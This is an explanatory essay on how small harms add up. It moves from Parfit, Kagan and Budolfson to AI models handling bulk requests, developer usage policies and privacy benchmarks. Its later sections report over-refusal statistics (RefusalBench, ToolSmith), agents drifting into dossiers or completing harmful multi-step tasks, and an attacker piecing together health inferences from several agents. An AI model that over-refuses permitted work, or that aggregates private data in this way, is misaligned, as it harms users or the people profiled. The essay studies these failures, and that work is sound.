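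Parfit later withdrew the principle. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, he argues that the effects of single acts are enough to explain these cases. He imagines a torturer's nephew who visits and presses the button once, when the machines are already half on. His uncle says that lightning switched them on. If other torturers had switched them on instead, the nephew's act would add exactly as much to the victims' pain, so it is hard to see why having human partners would make his act worse.

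Looking at single acts also avoids a mistake that comes from dividing a total equally. In one of Parfit's examples, four people standing on a platform are enough to raise a lift and save 100 miners. If a fifth joins them and we divide the lives saved equally, each person gets credit for 20. But the fifth person added nothing, and could have saved ten other people elsewhere. Dividing the total equally gives the right answer only when each contribution has the same effect, as each stolen bean does.

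### One purchase in 25

Some harms increase in steps. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. Most purchases seem to change nothing, so a customer who thinks factory farming is cruel might still decide buying one chicken is harmless.

But the customer doesn't know how many other people will buy a chicken that day. If 150 people buy one in all, any of them could have prevented the sixth crate by staying away. If 67 do, none of them could have changed anything. Without better information, the chance that the total is an exact multiple of 25 is one in 25. The expected harm is the chance of causing the harm multiplied by its size:

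1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate cancels out, so the answer would be the same if the butcher ordered 100 chickens at a time. Kagan accepts one exception. A customer who somehow knew that exactly 66 others would buy a chicken could buy the 67th without doing any harm.

He also argues that every case like the torturers' must contain a trigger. Suppose a victim is wired to a machine with 1,000 switches. Asked about being in pain, the victim answers "no" when all the switches are off and "yes" when all of them are on. The answer must change somewhere in between, so at least one switch changes how the victim feels. Anyone who flips a switch runs some risk of flipping that one.

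### Vague harms and reliable buffers

Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that some harms have no sharp trigger. The victim has to change the answer at some point, but which point may be arbitrary. It might be switch 388 one day and switch 412 another, without any change in feeling at either. *What Is the Point of Helping?* agrees with her and calls Kagan's approach untenable.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that people misdescribe such cases. Either many contributions each do a little harm or a few of them do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same either way. This argument is convincing for harms that come in measurable amounts. For example, nobody can say which complaint made a caseworker "overworked", but each one took 20 minutes to answer. The argument is less convincing for pain, because there may be nothing to measure beyond what the victim can feel.

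In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Budolfson (2018) accepts for the sake of argument that triggers exist, but disputes the one-in-25 chance because people often know roughly how far away the trigger is. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if sales passed 18,000. For one purchase to have the same expected harm as making one extra T-shirt, it would need a one-in-5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000, and its real chance is far lower.

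Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a T-shirt is then about one in 80 billion. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives an expected effect of about one sixteen-millionth of a T-shirt. Budolfson argues that real supply chains also have buffers, such as meat that goes out of date in shops, which absorb small changes in demand before they reach a farm.

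His objection shows that nobody can calculate the expected harm without knowing how the system works. But the result also depends on how reliable the buffer is. If there is a 1% chance that the T-shirts become fashionable, and sales would then be equally likely to fall anywhere between 15,000 and 25,000, the expected effect rises to about one two-hundredth of a T-shirt, which is still small but 80,000 times the earlier figure.

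Alastair Norcross, who had made an argument like Kagan's, replied that the objections fail, and that even significantly different figures would not justify the behaviour. If buffers cut the expected harm of buying a chicken from one chicken to a tenth of a chicken, buying it would still be wrong for anyone who thinks a chicken's suffering matters more than ten times as much as the pleasure of a meal. That defence no longer works if the figure is one sixteen-millionth. Nefsky has also drawn on Budolfson's argument to question whether very small chances can explain what individuals should do, according to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020).

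### Sharing out a safe total

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote about "accumulative harms", such as air pollution, where a single contribution may be harmless but the total is not. A complete ban would often be excessive, because people need to drive and run factories. Feinberg argued that an authority should decide how much is safe and share it out, and that people do wrong when they exceed their share.

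If a lake can safely absorb 1,000 kilograms of waste a year and 50 factories use it, an equal division gives each factory 20 kilograms. A factory that releases 30 has broken the rule, and nobody has to prove that the extra ten kilograms killed any fish. Equal shares avoid the disputes about triggers and buffers. They also let honest users do a reasonable amount, as the limit of six grant applications a year was meant to.

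Giving each contributor a share of a total depends on someone who can measure the total, divide it fairly and enforce the division. A large factory, for example, may argue that it deserves a larger share than a small one. For comments and complaints written with AI, no authority sets a total across all the companies whose models could write them, so each company has to decide what to do without knowing its share.

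### A reply as a policy

Kagan's customers decide separately, but copies of the same AI model have the same training and tend to treat similar requests alike. Deciding how the model should respond to a request is therefore more like setting a policy than casting one vote. A model that is disposed to help with a certain request will help most of the people who make it. Its answers may vary, but its disposition determines roughly how often it helps.

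Very small risks therefore matter. Parfit argued that nuclear engineers must not ignore a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe from each component, because many reactors with many components will soon run that risk a million times. Similarly, if one in a million replies of some kind leads to a serious injury, a model that gives a billion of them will contribute to about 1,000 serious injuries.

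Buffers also offer less protection when a model influences many purchases. One customer almost certainly can't make Richard print more T-shirts. But suppose a shopping assistant recommends his T-shirts to everyone who wants a present for a philosopher, and 4,000 extra people buy one. In a typical month, sales would rise from 15,000 to 19,000, and Richard would print 5,000 more. Budolfson's objection is therefore much weaker when applied to a widely used model than to a single shopper.

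The comparison with a policy has limits, because answering one user doesn't cause the model to answer the others. The developer does cause the total harm by training the disposition, so the argument applies most directly to the developer. For a model in a conversation, the argument is a reason to distrust the thought that one reply can't matter, since that thought would be just as persuasive in every similar conversation.

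It also leaves open which conversations count as similar. Glover discusses this difficulty with the question "What if everyone did that?" The answer may depend on whether "that" means "breaking a promise" or "breaking a promise to save a life". A model can sensibly group requests it cannot tell apart. If a user claims to be a nurse and nothing else in the conversation supports or undermines the claim, the group includes people who would make it falsely.

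### One misuse in 10,000

Suppose many people ask an assistant how to look up the owner of a house in public land records. Most of them are buyers, or neighbours with a broken fence, and the answer saves each of them time worth $2. One user in 10,000 uses it to find and harass somebody, which does $5,000 worth of harm. For every 10,000 replies, the benefit is

9,999 × $2 = $19,998

and the harm is $5,000. Helping comes out ahead by $14,998, or about $1.50 per reply.

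If the model gives a million of these replies, 100 people suffer harassment. Judging each request separately would overlook them, but looking only at the 100 victims could also mislead, because it leaves out about $2 million of benefit to everyone else. On these figures the harm totals $500,000, so the model should still help. The harm would outweigh the benefit if each misuse did more than about $20,000 of harm. At $50,000 per misuse, for example, 10,000 replies would do $30,002 more harm than good, and the model should not give the answer in that form.

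Here the benefit and the harm both grow in proportion to the number of replies, so the number doesn't affect which is larger. It does matter when harm grows faster than the number of replies, as it does when a court is close to capacity.

Adding up dollars also hides who bears the harm. The 100 victims get none of the benefit, and some people would say that no number of $2 savings could make up for what happened to them. The calculation shows how large the harm and the benefit are, but it doesn't settle that moral disagreement.

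### Why the total is not each user's fault

Counting harm across users does not make each user responsible for it. The neighbour with the broken fence has done nothing to the 100 victims. Even Parfit's principle about sets of acts would not blame the neighbour. Parfit limits the group that does harm to the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Without such a limit, he points out, the group could include people who had nothing to do with the harm. The principle he applies to the torturers also requires that each of them knows the facts and expects enough others to join in.

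A model may still have to refuse the neighbour if the harm from the few who misuse an answer is large enough. When a pharmacy limits how many packets of a medicine each customer can buy, it inconveniences honest customers because of what others might do, but the pharmacist has no reason to accuse the honest ones of anything. An assistant should likewise explain a refusal without suggesting that the user is a harasser, and it should count the inconvenience to that user as a reason against refusing.

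The campaigner who knowingly orders 10,000 fake comments is responsible for all of them, even after dividing the work among 5,000 helpers, because the total is the result of one person's plan.

### "It would happen anyway"

People who want a harmful answer can often get it from another assistant or a search engine. Glover considers the same defence from a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. He thinks the scientist may be ignoring side effects, since refusing could influence colleagues and leave the scientist free to do something useful. But if refusing made no difference to the results, Glover would not condemn taking the job. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) agrees that abstaining is pointless when everyone else is certain to cause the harm anyway, and blames them for it.

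Others think that taking part is wrong in itself. Glover discusses a line from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, in which Solzhenitsyn accepts that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not with his help. Glover objects that when people keep themselves blameless in this way, others may suffer for it.

For an AI model, the defence is partly a factual claim about what users do after a refusal, and it applies to honest users too. In the land-records example, suppose that 80% of both groups would find the answer elsewhere. For every 10,000 requests, refusing would then prevent only $1,000 of harm and lose only about $4,000 of benefit. The harm prevented is still a quarter of the benefit lost, so the case for helping is no stronger or weaker.

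The balance changes only if one group is more persistent than the other. If 95% of the harassers keep looking but half the honest users give up, refusing prevents $250 of harm and costs about $10,000 in lost benefit. If the harassers are mostly acting on impulse and only 20% keep looking, while 80% of the honest users do, refusing prevents $4,000 of harm and costs about $4,000 in lost benefit. A company that relies on this defence therefore needs evidence about both groups.

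The defence is also weak when several companies use it at once. Suppose three companies each have an assistant that could write the 10,000 fake comments. If two of them are certain to agree, the third's refusal changes nothing. But if all three reason this way, the campaigner will always succeed, and each company can use the other two as its excuse. They are in the same position as the two people who fired at once.

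Parfit's 1988 draft suggests that if refusing can't make things worse, and there is even a slight chance that enough others will refuse too, then refusing is the better choice. This applies to the fake comments, because an assistant that declines to invent 10,000 residents deprives no honest user of anything. The argument doesn't cover the land records, where one company's refusal would make things worse by leaving some neighbours without an answer while harassers went to a competitor.

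## How should a model decide when a request is harmless once but not many times?

A model can't add up what everyone asks of every assistant, but it can often tell how much one user wants. Its developer's published rules are the obvious place to look for guidance, although they only occasionally address quantity.

### OpenAI's rules on privacy

OpenAI publishes usage policies for its customers and a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bars customers from aggregating or profiling other people's private or sensitive information without authorization. This rule covers collections as well as single disclosures, but only of information that is already private or sensitive. It doesn't settle what to do about public facts that become revealing only in combination. Another clause covers some of these cases by forbidding customers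 to infer sensitive attributes from people's behaviour or traits. It would apply to someone who used a list of purchases to work out which shoppers have cancer, even if every purchase looked innocent.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to refuse requests for private information "even if the information is available somewhere online". Whether information is private depends partly on context. The model should give a user the mayor's office number, for example, but not the mayor's personal mobile number.

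In one of the document's examples, a user who wants a business partnership with a company called Acme asks for a list of all its employees with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details and suggest a better way to approach Acme. The document counts a flat refusal as a mistake, along with an elaborate plan to collect names from LinkedIn, guess everyone's email address and send test messages to see which ones bounce. In another example, a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the model should supply a list with contact details.

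The answers differ because estate agents publish their phone numbers so that strangers will call, whereas Acme's employees never invited strangers to their homes. The number of people can't explain the difference, since both users want contact details for many people. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity would give the same answers.

### Where the rules mention scale

Some of OpenAI's rules refer to quantity. The red lines in its 2025 Model Spec, which are commitments that apply wherever people use the models, rule out mass surveillance and "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The document lets a model write a persuasive speech for an election candidate, but notes that the usage policies prohibit generating political messages at scale.

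OpenAI's current usage policies forbid political campaigning and lobbying. Read literally, that could cover a resident's single letter asking a regulator to change a rule, which OpenAI presumably doesn't want to prevent. The model has to judge for itself when such letters amount to a campaign.

The 2025 Model Spec says a model should not avoid topics in a way that would shut some viewpoints out of public life if repeated at scale. This argument for treating a reply as a policy applies equally to helping and refusing.

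The usage policies forbid spam without defining how many messages count as spam, and they don't mention scraping. A crawl that knocked a website offline might break the rule against compromising other people's systems, but one that only raised the site's costs probably would not.

OpenAI's most explicit rule against dividing up work protects its own models. Customers may not use the models' answers to prepare training material for a competing model, either directly or through someone acting for them. OpenAI gives a safety reason similar to Anthropic's for objecting to distillation, and it has the same commercial interest. OpenAI's ban on deceit would cover a campaigner who splits 10,000 fake comments among helpers, but it has no explicit wording about helpers.

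OpenAI once took a blunter approach. According to the change log for its policies, it clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tweet or Instagram generators. A rule like that is easy to apply, but it stops people who want help with just one post.

The policies of two other large developers, Anthropic and Google, also mention scale without defining it or setting a numerical limit. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids artificial political movements that misrepresent their scale, as well as bulk automated messages to public officials that hide their artificial origin. That describes the 10,000 comments better than anything in OpenAI's policies. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbids spam, tracking people without their consent and disrupting other people's services, which would cover a reckless crawl.

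Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response for the whole group. This helps more when many users each ask once than when one user asks many times.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Instructions don't address most questions about quantity.

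Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes minimizing harm as respecting firm limits and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Under the new version, models should also act with care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both ideas apply to harm caused by volume. Sending 3,000 complaints to a small office will predictably swamp it and affect its caseworkers, but a model that considers only the complaint it is writing will not foresee this.

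A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and information from tools, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. The section is mainly meant to help the model understand what the user wants, but the same information could also reveal that today's product review is the user's fortieth this week. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the section warns models not to overgeneralise from what they know about a user. This matters for judging quantity, because someone who wanted fake reviews last month may want an honest one today.

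The revision also lets users override the rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions, which they could not do in the 2025 version. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he consulted an AI model whose answer was that it made no practical difference. Letting users decide makes sense when they bear the side effects, for example by spending their own money. It makes less sense when an agent's requests slow down a stranger's website, because the user can't accept the slowdown on the owner's behalf. The general instruction to minimize harm still covers harm to the owner.

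Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The older Acme example has the same weakness. A model should refuse to give out even one employee's credit card number, so the example doesn't show whether it matters that the user wants everyone's. A request for only the names and job titles of all 900 employees would be more instructive.

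Even a perfect example would not guarantee good behaviour. KIberblick notes that OpenAI itself says the models people use do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Questions a model can answer during a task

Without a numerical limit, a model can still work through a few questions about what the user wants:

- What will exist when the work is finished?
- What would that total reveal, or whom would it burden, that a single item would not?
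- Who would bear the cost?
- Did those people agree to it?
- What ordinary purpose would explain the number?

Most bulk work is easy to judge. Suppose a choir wants thank-you letters, one for each of its 300 donors. Each donor probably expects to hear back, so the model can start writing without asking the choir anything.

People who agree to receive one item have not agreed to receive an unlimited number. Magazine editors who invite submissions expect a story or two from each writer, and nobody would take the invitation as consent to read 400 from one person.

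When a request is legitimate, the user's situation usually explains the quantity. A teacher wants 28 versions of a quiz because there are 28 pupils in the class. A landlord with 12 applicants for a flat wants 12 letters asking for references. If the same landlord wants background checks on 4,000 people, letting the flat no longer explains the quantity.

A large number can therefore be evidence of a bad purpose, besides making the harm larger. Suppose that 10 million people ask an assistant for product reviews and that 1% of them, or 100,000, intend to deceive shoppers. One deceiver in ten wants 500 reviews at once, while only one honest user in 100,000 does. That makes 10,000 requests for 500 reviews from deceivers and 99 from honest users, so the proportion that come from deceivers is

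10,000 / (10,000 + 99) ≈ 99%

A request for one review came from a deceiver only about 1% of the time. For other tasks, a large number may be no reason for suspicion, such as when honest and dishonest users are equally likely to want 10,000 catalogue entries translated. A model won't have figures like these, but it can consider whether honest people ever want that many.

When the requests look harmful in total, the model may still be able to help in a narrower way. The best alternatives barely inconvenience honest users and don't help dishonest ones.

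### From one nurse to the whole clinic

A conference organiser asks for a nurse's career history because he has to introduce her talk. The model can look up where she trained and worked and what she has published. She probably put most of this online for people like him.

Another user wants the same information about all 40 nurses at a clinic. The result would be a staff list, which the clinic may have chosen not to publish, with a short biography of each person. If the clinic provides abortions, an opponent could use the list to find staff to harass. At any clinic, it could help a fraudster pose as a colleague. The nurses would be the ones harmed, and none of them agreed to the risk. But a recruiter, a union organiser or a reporter investigating staff shortages might also want the list, so a model can't infer the user's purpose from the number of names alone.

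A patient could reasonably ask about the three nurses who run a diabetes course. The request becomes harder to justify when the user asks about everyone instead of people with a relevant role, or asks for facts that the nurses and the clinic did not publish for patients. There is no particular number of nurses at which the request stops being harmless.

At that point the model can ask what the list is for, or suggest something narrower. The reporter may need only the number of nurses who left each year and how long they had worked there. If the story is about lapsed licences, an agent could check each name in the official register and list only the nurses whose licences have lapsed. The reporter should then confirm those results.

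Statistics can still expose individuals in a small group, as the payroll totals did. If the full list had ten facts about each nurse, about 12 of the 400 facts would also be false at the 3% error rate in the dossier study.

### From one review to 500

If a customer wants help reviewing a kettle they bought, the model can ask what they liked and disliked, then write it up. It can also write six reviews for someone who bought six products, or ten drafts of one review for someone who will choose only one to post.

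A model that would write one product review should refuse to write two if both are about the same kettle and will appear under different names. The second review hardly affects the kettle's rating, but it is a lie about how many customers there were. The model should refuse to write even one review for a café owner who wants to pose as a satisfied diner. If someone asks for 500 reviews, the model can assume they are fake unless something else explains the number.

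A request for hundreds of reviews sometimes has a good explanation. A company may have recorded comments from 500 customers and want each customer's comments turned into a written review. The model can do this if it adds nothing of its own and the customers approve the text before it is published.

A programmer may also need 500 reviews to test how a shop's website displays them. The model could write them about an absurd product, such as a kettle that sings opera. They would work just as well for the test, and a fraudster would have to rewrite every one before posting it about a real kettle.

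If a shop has too few reviews, the model could instead draft a message inviting its real customers to leave some, or write a description of the kettle in the shop's own name. Readers know how much weight to give a shop's praise for its own kettle when they know the shop wrote it.

### From 20 pages to 2 million

An agent that reads 20 pages of a council's website to find the rules on garden sheds does no more than a patient visitor would. But if each page is 2 megabytes, copying 2 million planning applications from the same site would transfer 4 terabytes. At five cents a gigabyte, that would cost the council $200, compared with a fifth of a cent for the 20 pages. Even at one page a second, the job would take 23 days.

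Here the answer changes gradually with the number of pages. By a few hundred pages, the agent should be pausing between requests and following robots.txt. By a few thousand, it should have looked for a bulk file. For 2 million, it should normally use an official data service or have the council's permission.

The user may not need all the pages anyway. Suppose a researcher wants to know what proportion of applications the council refuses. A random sample of 10,000 has a margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, of at most

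1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0098

or about one percentage point. The agent could collect that sample in less than six hours at one page every two seconds, and it would fetch only 0.5% of the pages. But a sample would be little use to someone looking for a handful of corrupt decisions, who may have to check every application.

Collecting pages more slowly, or collecting only a sample, deals with the burden on the site. Neither is enough for sensitive pages such as dating profiles, because a sample of 10,000 profiles would still expose 10,000 people.

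### Keeping count during a long task

An agent's instructions often don't ask for a large number of actions, even when the agent ends up taking many. Suppose a buyer asks an agent to find out whether a small supplier is reliable. The agent checks the company's accounts, which name its director. A search for the director finds an old bankruptcy, the bankruptcy record names his former wife, and her social media posts mention his drinking. Each search follows sensibly from the one before, but after 60 searches the agent has dossiers on two people when the buyer asked about a company.

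OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in details that users leave out while controlling the real effects of their actions. If the supplier agent judges only the next step, it will miss the problem, because no single extra search seems like a reason to stop. It should review the whole task from time to time and ask whether it would have accepted the task if the buyer had requested everything gathered so far in the first message. A first message asking for an ex-wife's account of a supplier's drinking would have looked odd.

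These reviews need not take much effort. An agent could do one after 10 pages, then after 20, 40, 80 and so on. That schedule would require only 18 reviews over 2 million pages, compared with 20,000 if the agent did one every 100 pages. A great deal can happen between the later reviews, so the agent should also stop to check whenever it starts investigating a new person or collecting a new kind of information. In the supplier's case, the first mention of the former wife would have prompted a review long before the sixtieth search.

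Limits set before a task begins can also help. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI requires the user and the assistant to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. OpenAI calls this the scope of autonomy. Each scope includes a timer, and when the time runs out the assistant must stop until it has a new scope. In one example, an assistant booking a business trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours.

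Limits on money and time mainly protect the user. A budget of $4,000 would also pay for 250 dossiers at $16 each. The suggested scope record has fields for tools, time and cost, but none for the number of people investigated, pages fetched or messages sent. The buyer and the agent could use its space for additional details to specify that the agent will investigate only the company and fetch no more than 300 pages from any one site.

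An agent can lose track of such a limit. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, the system drops part of it. An agent that relies on the conversation to track its first 200 pages may therefore restart its count from zero. A tally stored outside the conversation would prevent this.

Agents can also divide the work among sub-agents. The 2025 Model Spec requires sub-agents to operate under the same scope, and according to Mowshowitz, the new version adds that the model should not delegate to avoid restrictions. For these rules to limit volume, all the sub-agents have to share one total. If ten sub-agents each have a separate allowance of 300 pages, together they can request 3,000 from the site.

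OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that take on continuing responsibilities for a user. Users can set rules for them, and a separate check takes place before they act. Suppose someone tells an agent like this to monitor a neighbour's public posts. On most days it will find nothing of interest, but after a year it may have worked out when the house is usually empty. A check that looked only at each day's search would approve every one, because no single search is harmful by itself.

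Stopping halfway can also do harm. If an agent stops after sending 5,000 of 10,000 product-recall notices, half the customers will not know their heater is dangerous. The agent should raise any doubts before it starts sending. It could write five notices, show them to the user with the list of recipients, and start sending once the user approves.

### What the model can't see

All of this depends on the model having information about the total, which it often lacks. OpenAI says that when another company builds a product on its models, the model can't detect whether there is a separate user or what happens to its answers. Someone who splits 500 fake reviews across 500 conversations will probably get them all, unless the provider notices the connection.

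The model's judgement can still help with people who ask for everything at once because they are in a hurry or don't realise they are doing anything wrong. For example, a shop owner who thinks everybody invents reviews may accept the model's offer to draft a message asking real customers for reviews instead.

### Journalists and researchers

Caution about high-volume requests could do the most harm to reporters and researchers, who often have good reasons for working in bulk. A reporter may also be unable to explain the purpose of a request without exposing a source.

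The 2025 Model Spec tells models to assume good intentions and accepts that this will allow some misuse. For example, a model should tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. But its privacy rule could obstruct a reporter. The rule lets a model share information about public figures if the information is generally public and unlikely to cause harm if disclosed. A report that a mayor gave contracts to a cousin will harm the mayor. If a model refused to help for that reason, the rule would protect the officials who most need scrutiny. A model should not count reputational damage from true facts about someone's public duties as a reason against helping.

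Asking about purpose burdens an honest user less than refusing does, since they can answer in half a minute. But liars can answer too, so a plausible answer shouldn't be enough to get help with everything. Asking which facts the user needs is more useful. The reporter can say that the story requires contracts, company directors and family ties without revealing who suggested it.

A researcher who can't say in advance which facts will matter may still get less help than before. Even the volunteers who had read their own dossiers disagreed about when an assistant should refuse. In such cases, a model should decide based on how much harm could result. It can be generous with 2 million planning applications, where the worst likely result is a bill for the council, and stricter with the names of staff at an abortion clinic.

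### Should users answer for their own totals?

Some people would say that an AI model should be as neutral as a spreadsheet, which can hold a list of nurses for any purpose. On this view, the user decides how much to make and should take the blame if it does harm. OpenAI partly agrees. The 2025 Model Spec says that a model must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, and it treats some misuse of helpful answers as the user's fault, for which OpenAI may act against the user's account. The new version, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they really want.

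This objection is right when the total affects only the user. If someone wants 500 poems about a cat, or wants to spend a month's wages on an agent that generates chess puzzles, the model should help, perhaps after warning them about the cost. It shouldn't decide for them that 50 poems would be enough.

This argument is less convincing when the harm falls on other people. An agent that compiles the list of nurses does more than a spreadsheet, since it finds the names, checks them and fills in the details. A human assistant who did that work for a stalker, knowing what it was for, would share the blame. Declining also doesn't make the model an enforcer, because it can refuse to write 500 fake reviews without reporting the user or trying to stop them from writing the reviews by hand.

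Holding users responsible afterwards also requires finding them. A nurse who receives threats at home may never learn that a list exists, let alone who asked for it.

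## How can a model's judgement about volume be tested?

A developer that wants its model to treat a list of three nurses differently from a list of 40 needs a way to test whether it does. Several benchmarks, or standard tests, come close to measuring this. Most measure whether a model reveals private facts, one by one or in combination. Others measure whether it refuses to profile people, or whether it notices harm that builds up over a long task.

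### Private facts in an assistant's memory

The first tests involved one or two secrets at a time. ConfAIde (2024) tested models on tasks such as summarising a meeting without giving away secrets, and GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens (2024) tested what agents disclosed while using simulated tools.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, gave models far more information to keep track of. They invented ten people, each with about 147 personal details such as debts, illnesses and court cases, and put them into the model's memory. The model then wrote messages on each person's behalf, for example to a landlord or a loan officer. A typical message needed about seven of the details, and about 84 others were inappropriate to share.

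A detail counted as a violation if the model revealed it even once in a task where it should have withheld it. One message to a landlord about lease terms, for example, mentioned that the state nursing board had suspended the tenant's licence. Over about 46 tasks per person, each run five times, 25% of the details counted as violations for GPT-5 and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 15%, but it included only 44% of the details the messages needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

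With one run per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% of details after one task to 9.6% after 40. That doesn't mean the model became more careless. The measure can only go up, because each leak stays in the count. A model with a steady 0.25% chance of leaking each detail in each task would reach almost the same figure:

1 − 0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.095

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested details that become sensitive only when combined, unlike those in CIMemories, where a detail such as a divorce case number is private by itself. For example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third shows that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. The benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases like this, and the researchers checked that no single conversation revealed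 the secret. The model then did an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, such as writing a packing list for the next appointment.

When the model had all the earlier conversations, it revealed the whole secret in 23% of cases. With six memory systems, which store notes and retrieve a few of them for each task, it did so in 6% to 14% of cases. The lowest figure came from LangMem, which had supplied all the key facts only 60% of the time. When the facts did reach the model, it revealed the secret in about 14% of its answers, the same as with the worst system. Fewer secrets came out with LangMem because it lost information, and anyone who looked only at the final answers could have mistaken this for discretion. These results come from a small model that completed at most a fifth of the tasks, so larger assistants may behave quite differently.

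Commercial assistants seem to base refusals mainly on the type of fact involved. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what they remember, found refusals in 31% of cases involving identifiers but only 5% of those involving preferences. An assistant that follows this pattern would protect a passport number but could fail to protect a secret that somebody pieces together from shopping habits.

### Answers that are safe only separately

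*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies an attacker who collects pieces of information on purpose from several AI agents, each of which holds one table of records. One table matches customer numbers to names, another matches them to purchases, and a third covers insurance claims. The attacker can question all the agents to learn that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

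The 119 scenarios included harmless conclusions that also required several tables, so an agent could not do well by refusing everything. The attacker, played by Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan of what to ask. Some of the results were:

| Defending model and method | Sensitive conclusions blocked | Harmless conclusions reached |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, step-by-step reasoning only | 34% | 66% |
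| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the sensitive combinations and earlier questions | 39% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, also estimating what the questioner knows | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents sharing their histories and voting | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-5, step-by-step reasoning only | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-5, told the sensitive combinations and earlier questions | 92% | 64% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini did no better than an agent that refused about a third of requests at random. It blocked 34% of the sensitive conclusions, so the attacker got at least part of the answer in the other 66%, and the harmless requests also succeeded 66% of the time.

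GPT-5 did much better when the agents were told which combinations were sensitive and what the attacker had already asked, but Gemini improved very little. A provider therefore can't assume that its model will make good use of a summary of an account's activity. Real assistants also have no list of sensitive combinations to consult.

The figures overstate caution somewhat, because Patil and colleagues counted a conclusion as blocked whenever the attacker failed completely, including through its own mistakes. The harmless requests succeeded at most 76% of the time under any method, which suggests such mistakes were common.

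### Refusals to profile people

Whether a model refuses to compile a dossier depends heavily on the set-up, such as whether web search is on. DeepSeek V3, however, refused none of Chen and colleagues' requests with search on or off. Lin, Pi and colleagues report in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research mode often refused direct requests for a profile, while their own system built detailed profiles of the same kind. They give no refusal rates and profiled only themselves.

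A low refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model is dangerous. Meta AI's research mode refused none of Chen and colleagues' 30 requests, but fewer than 1% of the facts it returned were correct. Those false profiles would be of little use to a stalker, though they could still hurt someone.

A high refusal rate can also be a fault. *ToolSmith* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored below much smaller models on some search benchmarks because it declined to identify people, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models the same prompts about biological research and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written to be legitimate. The average refusal rate was 30% when only outright and indirect refusals counted, and 47% when partial help and failures to respond counted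 too.

### Harm that builds up during a task

Most safety tests for agents are too short to show harmless actions adding up to harm. According to *AgentDoG2* (2026), existing test collections average between 1.5 and 7 tool calls per task, far fewer than the 60 searches made by the agent that was checking a supplier.

Newer tests are longer. *AgentDoG2* introduces one in which models read the record of a finished task and identify what went wrong. A model that can spot a problem afterwards may not stop in time when it is doing the work, however. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents while they work, using a simulated user who adapts each request to what has happened so far, and penalises both harmful actions and unnecessary refusals. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often completed harmful tasks whose steps each looked legitimate.

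Many of these tests involve an attacker, but the supplier's agent had an honest user with an ordinary question. *HINTBench* (2026) is closer to that case because it covers failures that arise under harmless instructions. It also marks the step where each failure began. These tests still don't measure how much is too much, because an agent can fail them through one bad action, such as relying on expired permission, whatever the total volume.

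### The missing test

No published test seems to vary the quantity a user requests while holding everything else fixed. The closest is a smaller experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues, which instead varied how much the model knew. Using GPT-5 and five of the invented people, they kept the number of useful details in memory constant and gradually added private ones, starting from none. Violations rose steadily, while the model included the useful details as often as before.

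Tests of mass content generation have the same gap. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asks models to write posts supporting claims from state propaganda, then records whether each post strengthens, repeats or weakens the claim. One such post matters much less than 10,000 of them, but the score depends on the content of each post, not on the number of posts.

### A proposal for varying the quantity

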